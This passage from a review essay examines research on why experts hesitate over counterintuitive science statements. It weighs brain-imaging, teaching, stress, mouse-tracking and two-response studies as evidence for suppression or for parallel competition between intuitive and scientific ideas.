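Several brain areas were more active when the physicists judged counterintuitive physics statements than when they judged intuitive ones, including the lower frontal area on the left, the middle frontal areas on both sides and an area on the left that helps prepare movements. The researchers had also expected more activity in the anterior cingulate, but they found it only for biology statements. They suggest that the physicists were less certain of their biology answers and that uncertainty activates this area. This is plausible, but they didn't ask the physicists how certain they were.

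The evidence is weaker for physics alone than for both subjects combined. The combined analysis corrected for the number of voxels tested and found more activity in regions including the left lower frontal area and the anterior cingulate. The physics analysis used a more lenient threshold without that correction. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues also caution that each active cluster may span several areas, so it is unclear which part of the cluster produced the result.

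Another difficulty is that the physicists saw the statements in blocks of four of the same kind, whereas Shtulman and Valcarcel mixed the two kinds at random. After two tricky statements, a physicist might have become more careful about the next two. This extra care could increase response times and frontal activity even if the later statements caused no conflict. The researchers added some mixed blocks to make the pattern less obvious, but left them out of the analysis.

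Physicists moved on to a new statement about every 3.5 seconds in the intuitive physics blocks and about every 4.2 seconds in the counterintuitive ones. Reading more sentences per minute may be why a visual area at the back of the brain was more active in the intuitive blocks, but Allaire-Duquette and colleagues attribute the difference to more automatic processing.

### From an active area to a suppressed belief

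The researchers argue that the physicists were probably suppressing naive ideas, because frontal areas that become active when people suppress a response were more active for counterintuitive statements. This is a reverse inference, which means inferring a mental process from brain activity. It is stronger if other processes rarely activate the same areas.

Activity in the frontal areas seems to be weak evidence of suppression, because these areas also respond when people keep information in mind, redirect their attention, search their memory or feel unsure, and a difficult statement can make people do all of these. To use invented numbers, if an area became more active in 80% of tasks that require suppression and 10% of tasks that don't, someone who thought suppression was as likely as not should raise that estimate from 50% to 89% after seeing the activity. If the area also became active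 in 60% of the other tasks, which seems closer to how the frontal areas behave, the estimate should rise only to 57%.

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from similar activity. Dunbar describes a study in which advanced chemistry students and novices judged pictures showing molecules before and after a liquid turned to gas. The left lower frontal area was more active in the advanced students. Dunbar explains that they were classifying the pictures by meaning, while the novices relied more on how the pictures looked. Potvin and colleagues considered a similar explanation for their chemistry professors, who might have been retrieving knowledge and keeping it in mind. They preferred suppression partly because an area that helps plan movements was also active, which suggested that the professors had switched from one response key to the other. Switching would be some evidence that they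 had rejected a first answer, but the scans don't show that anyone switched.

Allaire-Duquette and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend treating their findings "with considerable caution", though they argue that comparing matched statements makes the inference more reliable. The comparison removes activity that comes from reading and pressing keys, but not the effects of difficulty, because the counterintuitive statements were also harder. The researchers' plain-language account, *What happens to naive ideas in an experts’ mind?*, leaves out the call for caution and concludes that science is unlikely ever to replace naive ideas.

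A better comparison would use physics statements that take as long to judge and produce as many errors as the counterintuitive ones but have no tempting wrong answer, such as obscure facts about materials. If the counterintuitive statements still produced more frontal activity, the difference would be harder to attribute to effort.

Even then, the scans couldn't show that the naive answer came first. The scanner recorded one image of the brain every two seconds, and the blood oxygen levels it measured change slowly, so experiments that track people's responses are better suited to that question. Scalp recordings of electrical activity (EEG) give much finer timing. According to Potvin and colleagues, researchers have linked a signal about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus to resolving conflict, including in a study of electricity by Zhu and colleagues (2019). But concluding from this signal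 that someone has suppressed a misconception is also a reverse inference.

### Looking for suppression more directly

Versteeg and colleagues scanned students in medicine and related subjects while they watched films of blood cells moving through vessels. Blood speeds up where a vessel narrows, because the same volume has to pass through a smaller space, but many people expect it to slow down, as traffic does on a narrowing road. The study compared 20 students who consistently judged the films correctly with 27 who consistently made this mistake. No brain area was significantly more active in the students who judged correctly, although extra activity would be expected if they were suppressing the mistaken idea.

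In some of their control films, the vessel did not narrow but the blood cell suddenly changed speed, which looks wrong to everyone. Among the students who understood, part of the lower frontal area was more active for the misconception than for an ordinary film, but it was also more active for these control films. So this area can be active when someone notices an error, even if they have no misconception to suppress.

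The study is weaker evidence that suppression never happens. The students who understood took about 2.5 seconds whether or not a film involved the misconception, so they showed no delay that would suggest suppression. But they answered the same question about narrowed vessels 42 times and could have settled on a simple rule after the first few. Versteeg and colleagues also assumed, without testing it, that these students had once held the misconception.

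Dumontheil and colleagues ran a more direct test by measuring suppression separately in the same people. They scanned 34 adolescents aged 11 to 15 while the participants judged science and mathematics statements, and again during two tasks that required holding back a response. In one, participants pressed a key for a colored square only if its color matched that of the previous square. In the other, they counted the digits on a screen, answering "two" to a pair of threes, for example.

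Counterintuitive problems activated six main areas, some frontal and some in the parietal lobes, farther back. Five partly overlapped with areas active in the colored-square task, and four with areas active in the counting task. Two tasks can use the same area in different ways, so the researchers also compared the detailed patterns of activity within each area. They found a reliable similarity only in the right parietal area, which they associate with attention and working memory. Adolescents with more activity in the shared areas during counterintuitive problems didn't reliably have more there during the suppression tasks.

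Dumontheil and colleagues found that the left lower frontal area was the only frontal location where earlier comparisons of experts and novices broadly agreed. In the adolescents, this area didn't overlap with the colored-square task at all, and only about 9 of its 134 voxels overlapped with the counting task.

Their performance did not support the suppression explanation any better. Once the researchers allowed for age and accuracy on the control problems, vocabulary predicted accuracy on the counterintuitive problems, but none of the suppression measures did.

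These results make it risky to interpret frontal activity as a sign of suppression, but they come from people who were still learning the science. The adolescents answered only 60% of the counterintuitive problems correctly, so many of them may have had no firm scientific answer to compete with the intuitive one. As with the Stroop task in Beijing, the tasks may also have measured the wrong kind of suppression.

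Suppression should succeed more often when people answer correctly, so another useful test is to compare right and wrong answers to the same kind of counterintuitive problem. Stavy and Babai (2010) did this with university-educated adults who judged which of two shapes had the longer perimeter. A shape with a larger area often looks as if it has a longer perimeter, even when it does not. Frontal areas were more active when the adults answered misleading problems correctly than when they got them wrong. The same comparison in Dumontheil's adolescents showed a difference only in parietal areas. Age and knowledge may explain the different results, and so may the tasks, since the adults solved one kind of geometry puzzle many times and the adolescents answered a mixture of science and mathematics questions.

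None of these studies involved changing activity in the frontal areas. Researchers can briefly disrupt activity in a small part of the brain with magnetic pulses through the scalp. If disrupting the left lower frontal area made physicists accept more naive ideas, but left them just as accurate on equally difficult statements without a tempting wrong answer, suppression would explain the frontal activity much better than effort. Unlike Alzheimer's patients, who may have forgotten the science, the physicists would still know the right answers once the pulses stopped.

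## What priming, teaching, practice and stress change

Scientists differ from other people in more than training, so comparing the two groups can't isolate what training does to the lag. Shtulman and Young avoided this problem in two experiments by randomly assigning what each student would see or learn, then checking whether the conflict between science and intuition shrank. They limited Shtulman and Valcarcel's task to life and matter, which schools teach early and often, so they could expect the students to know the science.

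### Pictures between the statements

In the priming experiment, 100 undergraduates judged 480 statements, such as "air occupies space" and "rainbows occupy space", as quickly as they could. The statements came in blocks of 80 with the same predicate, so after the first few, students only had to read the subject. That may be why correct answers took only about a second and the lag was 124 milliseconds, much shorter than the roughly half-second lag students had shown on more varied statements.

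Between statements, one group saw scientific images for two seconds at a time, such as force diagrams during the block about weight. A second group saw everyday photographs, such as dumbbells and scales, and a third saw only a cross. A force diagram should bring to mind the physicist's idea of weight, which applies to clouds, while a dumbbell should bring to mind heaviness, which doesn't.

Scientific images made students more accurate but no faster overall. Their odds of answering correctly were 1.57 times those of students who saw the cross (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.24) and 1.49 times those of students who saw the photographs. Shtulman and Young infer that both ideas of weight came to mind in every group, and that the images only helped students choose the scientific one.

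The accuracy result is weak evidence for this, because the images didn't reliably help more with counterintuitive statements than with intuitive ones, where there is no conflict to resolve. The accuracy gap may have narrowed in percentage points, since an odds ratio of 1.57 would raise a score of 80% to 86% but a score of 96% only to 97%. But the same pattern could appear if students paid more attention after seeing textbook diagrams. Shtulman and Young doubt this explanation because they would expect the everyday photographs to lower accuracy if images affected how carefully people answered, and accuracy didn't fall. Their argument isn't strong, since a picture of a dumbbell needn't make anyone careless.

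The lag did differ between two of the groups, at 103 milliseconds for students who saw everyday photographs and 140 for those who saw the cross. Shtulman and Young suggest that students without pictures had no cue to favor either meaning and so deliberated longer. But if the photographs strengthened the intuitive meaning, they should have made the scientific answer harder to reach. The difference may be due to chance.

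### Seven minutes of teaching

In the second experiment, which tested teaching, 138 undergraduates judged 240 statements, took a tutorial of about seven minutes on either life or matter, and then judged 240 new statements. The tutorial on life explained that all living things need nutrients, grow and reproduce. It also countered the idea that only moving things are alive, with examples such as algae, which seem not to move but are alive, and comets, which move but are not alive. The tutorial on matter did the same for the idea that matter is whatever people can see or touch. Afterward, 85% of the students answered all eight questions of a short quiz correctly, so most had paid attention.

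Every student judged statements about both subjects before and after the tutorial, and the untaught subject served as a control. By the second test, a student taught about matter had also practiced with the keys, grown used to the questions and perhaps become tired, but these changes should affect statements about life as well. Any extra improvement on matter should therefore come from the tutorial. Statements about life were easier, but this didn't bias the comparison because half the students learned about matter and half about life.

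*Can Science Beat Out Intuition?* (Young, Laca and colleagues, 2018), an earlier report on the same students, gives separate figures for the two subjects.

| Measure | Taught subject: before → after | Untaught subject: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | 10 → 4 points | 11 → 9 points |
| Lag | 106 → 85 milliseconds | 127 → 107 milliseconds |

Teaching raised students' accuracy on counterintuitive statements in the taught subject from 81% to 92%, so they made fewer than half as many mistakes. Even when measured in odds, this gain was larger on counterintuitive statements than on intuitive ones, which was not true of the effect of the pictures. A general increase in attention therefore doesn't explain the gain from teaching.

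The lag shrank by about 20 milliseconds in both subjects. Shtulman and Young later combined the subjects and found that the lag fell by 37 milliseconds, from 138 to 101, again with no sign that teaching contributed. Students became 166 milliseconds faster on counterintuitive statements in the taught subject and 178 milliseconds faster in the other. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between these gains implies that the tutorial made students at most about 13 milliseconds faster per statement. This result is much more precise than the comparisons of ten science professors with other adults.

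Some students may have learned both some science and how the experimenters classify things. The tutorial gave lightning as an example of something that isn't matter, which is as debatable as saying that fire isn't. A student who accepts the example will also know how to answer questions about rainbows and heat. The test came straight after the tutorial, so it doesn't show how long the gain lasted.

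### Resolving the conflict or avoiding it

Shtulman and Young describe two ways teaching could help. It might bring the scientific answer to mind before the intuitive one arises, so that people avoid a conflict between the two and become both faster and more accurate. Or both answers might still arise, but people would choose the scientific one more often, making them more accurate but not necessarily faster. The results match the second possibility, and Shtulman and Young conclude that people can learn to resolve the conflict but not to avoid it. Young, Laca and colleagues had instead tentatively predicted that teaching would also make students faster.

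The conclusion depends on how a stronger scientific answer should affect speed. In the evidence-gathering model of quick decisions, a stronger scientific answer should reach the threshold sooner, even if the intuition remains. The model therefore predicts that either kind of help will make responses somewhat faster, and if they don't get faster, that needs explaining in both cases.

One explanation is that the students used the time they had gained to be more careful. After a lesson about misconceptions, someone who sees the word "rainbows" may stop to check an answer they would previously have given at once. The lag would then stay the same even though the conflict was weaker. Shtulman and Young have made their data public, so other researchers could look for signs of this by fitting a decision model to the full range of response times for both right and wrong answers.

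As in Shtulman and Valcarcel's comparison of stronger and weaker students, the lag may be misleading because it is based only on correct answers, which probably included more of the harder statements after the tutorial. Suppose a student first gets 81 of 100 counterintuitive statements right, averaging 1.00 second each. After the tutorial, the student averages 0.97 seconds on statements of that difficulty but also gets 11 harder ones right, at 1.22 seconds each. The overall average is still 1.00 second, although the student has become faster on the easier statements. Shtulman and Young report that including wrong answers doesn't change their results, but the problem may remain, because the earlier mistakes may have been quick intuitive answers that the later correct ones replaced.

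Teaching can make people's quick answers correct in at least one other kind of problem. Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (*From bias to sound intuiting*, 2021) used a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. After a short explanation, most participants solved similar puzzles correctly, even under time pressure while also doing a memory task. The improvement lasted at least two months.

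The bat-and-ball problem is a single type of puzzle, and people may have learned a quick procedure for solving it. They also had much less experience with the prices of bats and balls than with air that seems to weigh nothing. Still, the two results are more alike than the contrast between "sound intuiting" and unavoidable conflict suggests. Shtulman and Young's students also gave more correct answers after teaching, and they still took only about a second. That helps anyone who needs to judge quickly and correctly, even if a lag of a tenth of a second remains.

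### Practice and years of use

Shtulman and Young attribute the shrinking lag to familiarity with the task, partly because the lag began shrinking before the tutorial. Over the six blocks of the first test, students' response times fell more for counterintuitive statements than for intuitive ones.

Part of the change may have come from students responding faster in general. Their average response time fell by 14% between the first test and the second, from 1,076 to 922 milliseconds. A 14% reduction would have cut the 138-millisecond lag on counterintuitive statements to 118. In the later analysis it fell to 101, so practice seems to have helped more with those statements. In the figures from Young, Laca and colleagues, however, the average lag fell by only 18%, slightly more than response times overall. The conclusion about whether practice eased the conflict itself therefore depends on how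 one analyzes the same responses.

If practice shortened the lag, "familiarity with the task" could mean that students got used to reading a word and pressing a key, or that they had practiced applying scientific ideas. Someone who has just decided that smoke has weight may find it easier to decide that fog does. The untaught subject is a good control for the tutorial, but it can't be used to separate these two effects because students practiced judging statements about both subjects. A better test would give some students the same amount of practice with unrelated statements, such as ones about capital cities, before testing them on life and matter.

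A seven-minute tutorial can remind students of a rule they learned at school, but people usually need much more repetition before they can apply a rule without thinking about it. Experts have used the science for years, whereas these students had typically taken four college courses in mathematics and science, and only 30% were majoring in a natural science. Their results therefore can't show that the lag would survive decades of daily use. The evidence for that comes mainly from the physicists and chemists who hesitated over statements in their own subjects.

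Longer study can at least change the answers people give when hurried, according to *Learning psychology changes deep-rooted beliefs about the nature of psychological phenomena*, which tested 315 psychology students in their first to fifth years and 62 other people of similar age. Participants rated whether mental phenomena come from the brain or the soul, both quickly and slowly. Those with more years of training favored the brain more, even in their quick ratings, but only if the training had given them greater knowledge of psychology. The study compared different students rather than following the same ones over time, so those who already favored the brain may have learned more or stayed longer. The result also doesn't show whether the belief in a soul still slows people down, because it concerns only which answers they give.

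### Children learning the same science

Young and Shtulman (2020), in *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding*, gave a shorter version of the teaching experiment to 142 children aged 5 to 12, recruited at playgrounds and a children's museum. Teaching raised accuracy on counterintuitive statements by 9.4 points in the taught subject and had no such effect in the other. The children's lag was 260 milliseconds. During the session, they became about 200 milliseconds faster on counterintuitive statements and hardly any faster on intuitive ones, but again the speedup didn't depend on which subject they had been taught.

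The children's lag was about twice as long as the students', but the children took about three times as long to answer. The lag was roughly 10% of the time the children spent on intuitive statements and 13% for the students, so the conflict was not proportionally smaller after more than ten further years of schooling.

That is less surprising if learning science creates the conflict in the first place. Young, Geddes and colleagues predict in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition in School-Age Children* that preschoolers would quickly and confidently deny that bubbles have weight, and that teaching them the science should lengthen their lag. This would be a useful test, because the lag should not grow if new knowledge simply replaced the old idea. But the prediction also makes an unchanged average lag harder to interpret, because teaching could lengthen the lag for children who are new to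 an idea and shorten it for those who already half know it.

Young and Shtulman also gave the children a children's version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, with nine questions such as "What do cows drink?", to which many reply "milk". Children who scored higher judged the statements more accurately before the tutorial and learned more from it, after allowing for age. They also answered faster, but their lag was no shorter.

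Young and Shtulman suggest that reflective children are better at thinking about their own ideas, which may help them change those ideas. But the test probably measured more than this. High scorers were also more accurate on the intuitive statements, where the first answer that comes to mind is correct, and they were faster, although children who habitually stop to think should have been slower. Some of the test questions also require knowledge, such as what hatches from a butterfly's egg. A child who reads well and knows a lot would do better on everything the researchers measured.

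### Judging under stress

People who have to decide quickly are often under stress, and stress can impair the frontal brain areas that researchers associate with suppression. If people need those areas to hold back an intuition, stress should make them slower or less accurate on counterintuitive statements. Merz, Dietsch and Schneider (2016), in *The impact of psychosocial stress on conceptual knowledge retrieval*, tested this with 40 young men, mostly students, in Germany. Half held an arm in ice water for up to three minutes while a stranger watched and filmed them. The others held an arm in warm water without being watched or filmed.

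About 20 minutes after the arm bath began, the men judged 80 of Shtulman and Valcarcel's statements, translated into German, with no time limit. The ice water had caused stress, as intended. The men exposed to it had higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol and rated the experience 41 out of 100 for stress, compared with 4 for the warm water.

Both groups showed the usual lag and accuracy gap, so neither depends on English wording. Stress had no detectable effect on accuracy or overall speed, but it did affect one comparison within the counterintuitive statements. The unstressed men responded faster to false ones, such as "coats produce heat", than to true ones, such as "pressure produces heat", while the stressed men showed no reliable difference.

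Merz and colleagues suggest that stress slowed the men's rejection of false statements that sound true, perhaps by weakening their ability to inhibit the childhood idea. Their hormone measurements don't fit that explanation very well. Men whose cortisol rose more took longer over false statements that sound true (a correlation of 0.36), but also over ones that sound false, such as "rain produces heat" (0.37), where there is no tempting idea to inhibit. Cortisol may make it harder to reject any false statement.

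The lack of an effect on accuracy is also weak evidence that stress does no harm. With 20 men in each group, Merz and colleagues had a good chance of detecting a difference in overall accuracy only if it was about 7 points or more. The men had no deadline, so they could take extra time to make up for any difficulty. The stranger had also left by the time they judged the statements, so the experiment tested the aftereffects of stress more than the effects of answering while being watched.

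## Whether the scientific answer has to wait for the intuitive one

The experiments on priming, teaching and stress measured how long people hesitate over counterintuitive statements, but not what they are doing while they hesitate. The usual explanation is that they are suppressing an intuitive answer. However, an expert's hesitation could arise in at least three other ways, and not all of them require a childhood theory to have survived training.

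### Four explanations of the same hesitation

Suppose a chemist takes 3.5 seconds to confirm that rocks are matter and 4 seconds to confirm that air is. Replacement with weak retrieval would mean that she has completely replaced her childhood theory of matter and is slower with air only because she seldom has to classify it. Suppression would mean that she first thinks air isn't matter, because she can't see or hold it, and spends the extra half-second rejecting that answer.

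In parallel competition, both answers come to mind together, and the intuitive one delays the choice of the scientific one. Alternatively, word associations alone may slow an expert down. If she has read "rock" and "matter" together more often than "air" and "matter", the statement that air is matter may feel less right even if she has no childhood theory left.

| Explanation | Hurried errors | What lengthens the lag | Path of the hand | Forced first answer |
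|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak retrieval | Guesses, so accuracy falls toward 50% | Seldom using the fact | Hesitant, with no steady pull to either side | Near chance, with little confidence |
| Suppression | Mostly the intuitive answer, so accuracy can fall below 50% | Time spent holding back the first answer | Toward the intuitive answer, then a turn | Usually intuitive, even from people who end up right |
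| Parallel competition | The intuitive answer, when it is the stronger one | Two answers of similar strength | Between the answers at first, then toward the stronger one | Right if the scientific answer is stronger, but with some doubt |
| Word association | Whichever answer the words suggest | Words that point to the wrong answer | Toward "true" when the words often occur together | Depends on the words, especially in a hurry |

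More than one of these explanations may apply to the same person. Hurried errors by non-scientists are evidence against weak retrieval as the only explanation, because the hurried participants tested by Roberts and colleagues did worse on teleological statements than guessing can easily explain. Kelemen's hurried scientists still rejected 71% of such statements, which is compatible with all four explanations.

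### Following the hand toward an answer

In a typical mouse-tracking experiment, a person reads a question and moves a cursor from the bottom of the screen to one of two answers in the upper corners. A computer records the cursor's position many times a second. People often start moving before they have finished deciding, so the path can show which answer they were considering along the way.

Feeney and Travers (2018), in *Are naïve and scientific theories accessed by reasoning processes sequentially or in parallel?*, used this method with 200 questions about ten fields of knowledge. Like Shtulman and Valcarcel, they included every combination of intuitively and scientifically true and false answers, which makes it possible to separate the influence of intuition from that of science. Suppose "true" is on the right and "false" is on the left. These invented figures show how many millimeters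 to the right of the middle the cursor might be soon after it starts moving, with negative numbers for positions to the left.

| Statement | If intuition acts first | If both act together, equally strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Rocks are matter (both say true) | 20 | 20 |
| Fire is matter (only intuition says true) | 20 | 0 |
| Air is matter (only science says true) | −20 | 0 |
| Numbers are matter (both say false) | −20 | −20 |

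If intuition acts first, the cursor initially heads for the intuitive answer regardless of the scientific one, so the paths for fire and rocks start out the same. If intuition and scientific knowledge act at the same time, they cancel out for fire and air, and the cursor goes up the middle until one outweighs the other.

Feeney and Travers found that participants were slower when science and intuition conflicted, as in earlier experiments. But the cursor movements showed no sign that intuitive theories influenced answers earlier than scientific ones did. Feeney and Travers conclude that people access the two kinds of belief "in parallel rather than in sequence".

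This is the most direct evidence that the scientific answer doesn't have to wait for the intuitive one, but its strength is hard to judge. Feeney and Travers's one-page conference summary doesn't report the number of participants or the smallest head start the experiment could have detected. The lag is only about a few tenths of a second, so finding no head start is convincing only if the experiment could have detected one that small.

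Mouse tracking can detect whether an intuitive answer comes to mind before the correct one. Travers, Rolison and Feeney (2016), in *The time course of conflict on the Cognitive Reflection Test*, tracked people's cursors while they solved the test's puzzles. The cursor first moved toward the tempting answer even when people eventually chose the right one. When people chose the tempting answer, the cursor did not move toward the right one beforehand.

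Travers, Rolison and Feeney, in *The temporal dynamics of base rate neglect*, found a similar order in judgments of probability. Suppose a room contains 95 nurses and five engineers, and a person chosen at random enjoys taking machines apart. Many people will say this person is an engineer without allowing for how few engineers there are. Participants in the experiment answered under time pressure, and such descriptions affected even their early cursor movements. The group sizes rarely interfered with their use of the descriptions, and when they did, it was only later in the movement.

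The results may differ because these puzzles usually require people to work something out, whereas someone who has learned that air is matter only has to remember it. A remembered fact can come to mind as quickly as an intuition, but a calculation usually takes longer. The method's success with the puzzles therefore doesn't show how well it detects short delays. If a calculation takes several seconds, that delay is much easier to detect than one of 0.2 seconds.

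Cursor paths also can't show how someone decided if they decided before moving, because they will go straight to the answer. Averaging paths can mislead too. If half the paths go straight to "true" and the other half head for "false" before turning sharply toward "true", their average is a gentle curve that matches none of them. *Advanced mouse-tracking analytic techniques for enhancing psychological science* therefore recommends distinguishing smooth curves, which would fit parallel competition better, from abrupt turns, which would fit suppression.

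A cursor path that bends toward the wrong answer also doesn't show why that answer was attractive. FindingFive's *Tutorial*, a guide to building such an experiment, gives the example of classifying a whale as a mammal or a fish. Researchers expect the cursor to stray toward "fish" because whales share properties with fish. This could happen without a surviving intuitive theory about whales, and the same may be true of biologists and tulips.

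### Words that often occur together

Shtulman and Legare (2020), in *Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations*, tested whether the conflict comes from associations between words or from ideas about the things the words describe. They asked 134 undergraduates to each judge 400 statements about life and matter as quickly as possible without sacrificing accuracy.

To measure word association, the researchers searched a database of millions of published documents. For example, for "petunias are alive", they calculated the share of documents mentioning petunias that also contain the word "alive". To measure intuitive theories of life, they asked the students to rate from 1 to 5 whether things move on their own, have goals and sense their surroundings. For intuitive theories of matter, the students rated whether people can see, feel and lift the things. The students rated only things they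 hadn't seen in the main task.

| Statement | Documents that also contain "alive" | Average rating | Correct | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owls are alive | 0.81% | 4.9 | 100% | 860 milliseconds |
| Petunias are alive | 0.76% | 3.5 | 89% | 1,064 milliseconds |
| Grass is alive | 0.52% | 2.8 | 88% | 824 milliseconds |
| Fire is alive | 0.61% | 2.2 | 77% | 1,191 milliseconds |
| Tables are alive | 0.18% | 1.1 | 100% | 903 milliseconds |

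Owls and petunias appear with "alive" about equally often, but students were faster and more accurate at judging that owls are alive, as the ratings predict. Grass is an exception to both measures, since students were slightly faster to confirm that grass is alive than that owls are.

On average, the ratings explained 35% of the variation in accuracy between statements and 26% of the variation in speed. Word association explained 10% of the variation in accuracy and 5% of the variation in speed. These figures hardly changed when Shtulman and Legare allowed for the overlap between the two measures.

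The figures for word association are probably still too high. They are averages of squared correlations, which can't be negative, so chance alone pushes them above zero. Each correlation covered 40 statements, so two unrelated measures would appear to explain an average of 1/39, or about 2.6%, of the variation, which is about half of the 5% for speed. Correcting for this makes little difference to the much larger figures for the ratings.

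Shtulman and Legare acknowledge that the comparison may have disadvantaged word association. The ratings came from the same students who judged the statements, whereas the documents came from many writers at different times. Counting documents also ignores how the words are connected, so "the sun revolves around the earth" and "the earth revolves around the sun" get the same score. People may also link the sun with being alive through mental images, even though only 0.6% of the documents that mention the sun contain "alive".

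A bigger problem is that the ratings measure how much something resembles an animal or a solid object, so they would predict the same results if people had no theory of life and took longer over less typical examples. The study makes it unlikely that word associations cause most of the conflict, but it doesn't show that a theory does.

Associations may matter more when people have less time. Shtulman and Legare describe an experiment in which Bright and Feeney asked people to evaluate arguments such as "mice have a certain disease, so squirrels have it too". Under time pressure, people's judgments depended more on how strongly they associated the two animals than on whether the animals belonged to the same biological group. Without it, the biological group mattered more. Shtulman and Legare's students had no deadline, so their results may understate how much associations contribute to people's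 mistakes under time pressure.

### Asking for two answers

Researchers who study reasoning also use the two-response method to test whether people need time to correct an intuition. People answer each question twice, first as quickly as they can and then after as much thought as they like. While giving the first answer, they have to keep something in memory, which leaves less capacity for working out the answer. If right answers depend on slow, deliberate correction, people whose second answer is right should have got the first one wrong.

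Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, used this method with questions that contain a mistake. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", even though they know the Ark was Noah's.

In the first experiment, 100 American participants memorized the positions of four crosses in a grid and then had five seconds to answer a question. They could choose one of two ordinary answers, choose "don't know", or indicate that the question couldn't be answered in that form. They then rated their confidence, identified the grid they had memorized and answered the same question again without a time limit. Half of their 20 questions contained a mistake. The second experiment tested another 100 people with a harder grid and a four-second limit.

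| Measure | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| First answers correct, distorted questions | 20% | 13% |
| Final answers correct, distorted questions | 36% | 34% |
| Correct final answers that were already correct the first time | 46% | 28% |
| Confidence in wrong first answers to distorted questions | 72% | 71% |
| Confidence in correct first answers to ordinary questions | 90% | 87% |

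In the first experiment, almost half of the correct final answers followed a correct initial answer. Beucler and colleagues describe similar results from logical puzzles such as the bat-and-ball problem, where people who answer correctly after thinking have often given the same answer immediately.

People in the second experiment don't seem to have guessed at random, although 28% of their first answers were correct, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Random guesses would have been spread about evenly across the three wrong answers, but more than 80% of the wrong first answers were the tempting one. People were also 88% confident in their correct first answers.

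Some of these quick successes may have occurred because people were generally ready to choose "can't be answered", since the instructions warned that some questions were impossible. In the second experiment, 14% of first answers to ordinary questions were wrong. Beucler and colleagues report that such errors were mainly "don't know" or the other wrong answer, so people probably chose "can't be answered" on less than 7% of the ordinary questions, compared with 13% of the distorted ones. That suggests people did detect some mistakes quickly, but this readiness could explain up to half of the apparent successes.

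The lower confidence in wrong answers suggests that people partly sensed their mistakes. Beucler and colleagues propose that the correct and incorrect ideas both come to mind quickly, and that people then give the stronger one as their first answer and feel more doubt when the two are close in strength.

They tested this proposal on 200 people by comparing the original questions with easier ones, in which Goliath, for example, replaced Moses. Correct quick answers rose from 13.5% to 28.9%, as the proposal predicts. It also predicts that people would feel more doubt when they missed the easier mistakes, but their confidence in wrong answers was almost the same (73% compared with 74%).

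These results count against the idea that people always need slow, deliberate effort to overcome an intuition, but they don't rule out quick suppression. First answers took about three seconds, so someone could think of "two", reject it and still answer correctly before the deadline. In the first experiment, correct first answers to distorted questions took 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 3.2 seconds for first answers overall. The extra time could come from suppression or competition. The two-response results also don't contradict the cursor paths on the Cognitive Reflection Test, because a person can be drawn to the wrong answer for a moment and still give the right one within a few seconds.

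The Moses illusion also shows that people can make this kind of mistake without an intuitive theory. People have no intuitive theory that Moses built the Ark. But Moses and Noah are both biblical leaders, and that similarity is enough to mislead people who know the story.

In *From Knowledge to Intuition*, Schoenmakers and De Neys (2026) apply the two-response method to counterintuitive science statements. They are studying how intuitive accuracy depends on the age at which people learn an idea, but their abstract for a May 2026 psychology conference in Barcelona includes no results. Testing scientists on statements from their own fields would best address the question about experts. If the scientists' first answers were right on nearly all the statements they eventually got right, slow correction couldn't explain their accuracy.

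### Holding back or switching

Another approach is to find out which mental abilities go with good performance. In *The roles of switching and inhibition in adult counterintuitive scientific thinking* (2026), Michelle Ellefson's group at the University of Cambridge compared inhibition with switching, the ability to change from one rule or way of thinking to another, in 167 adults. Switching was more strongly related than inhibition to how quickly and accurately people judged science statements. The researchers conclude that adults switch between old and new ideas instead of suppressing one of them.

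Ellefson describes the result less starkly in Gonville & Caius College's *How we understand complex ideas* (2026), explaining that people have to both ignore the false idea and switch from an intuitive mindset to a scientific one. However, switching ability was also related to performance on intuitive statements, where both ideas give the same answer and people have nothing to gain by switching. People who switch well may just be better at quick judgments in general.

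Brookman-Byrne, Mareschal and colleagues (2018), in *Inhibitory control and counterintuitive science and maths reasoning in adolescence*, found more support for suppression among 90 adolescents. Those better at withholding a response took longer over counterintuitive problems, and those better at ignoring misleading meanings got more of them right. Both results held after accounting for age, general ability and performance on control problems, so cleverness alone doesn't easily explain them. But Stricker and colleagues' students and Dumontheil's adolescents had shown no reliable link of this kind.

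Even a consistent link with inhibition or switching ability wouldn't show which answer comes first. People may have to inhibit one answer even when both arise together, and anyone who suppresses an intuitive answer then has to switch to the scientific one.

### Why the lag fits both suppression and competition

The chemist who takes 3.5 seconds to judge a statement about rocks and 4 seconds to judge one about air could be suppressing an intuition or choosing between two competing answers. If reading a statement and pressing a key take her 3 seconds, she spends 0.5 seconds deciding about rocks and 1 second deciding about air. If she is suppressing an intuition, she spends the extra half-second rejecting the thought that air isn't matter.

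Suppose that, under parallel competition, the scientific idea supplies evidence at 150 units a second and the intuitive idea at 50, and she answers when the balance reaches 100. For rocks, the two ideas agree, so the balance grows at 200 units a second and she needs 100/200 = 0.5 seconds. For air, they disagree, so the balance grows at 100 units a second and she needs 1 second. Her response times are the same as before, even though the intuitive answer does not start first and she never has to hold it back.

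Her mistakes wouldn't necessarily distinguish the two explanations either. Real evidence varies from moment to moment, so under competition she would sometimes get air wrong, particularly in a hurry, just as she would under suppression.

The predictions differ if she has to answer very early. In the competition model, 0.2 seconds of weighing the evidence leaves a balance of 20 units in favor of the scientific answer, so she would be right more often than not. Under suppression, she would still have the intuitive answer in mind and would usually be wrong. Researchers could test this by requiring answers at several moments, some almost immediately after the last word of the statement appears. On facts people know well, accuracy should fall below 50% before recovering if the suppression model is right, and rise steadily from 50% if the competition model is right.

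The effect of learning could also help distinguish competition from suppression. If the chemist's scientific idea strengthened to 250 units a second, her lag would fall from 0.5 seconds to about 0.17 under the competition model, but could stay the same under suppression. The evidence is mixed. Shtulman and Young's tutorial made students more accurate without shortening their lag. But Shtulman and Legare found that students who had taken more science and math courses were somewhat faster on counterintuitive statements (correlations of about 0.2 for both life and matter), and no faster on intuitive ones.

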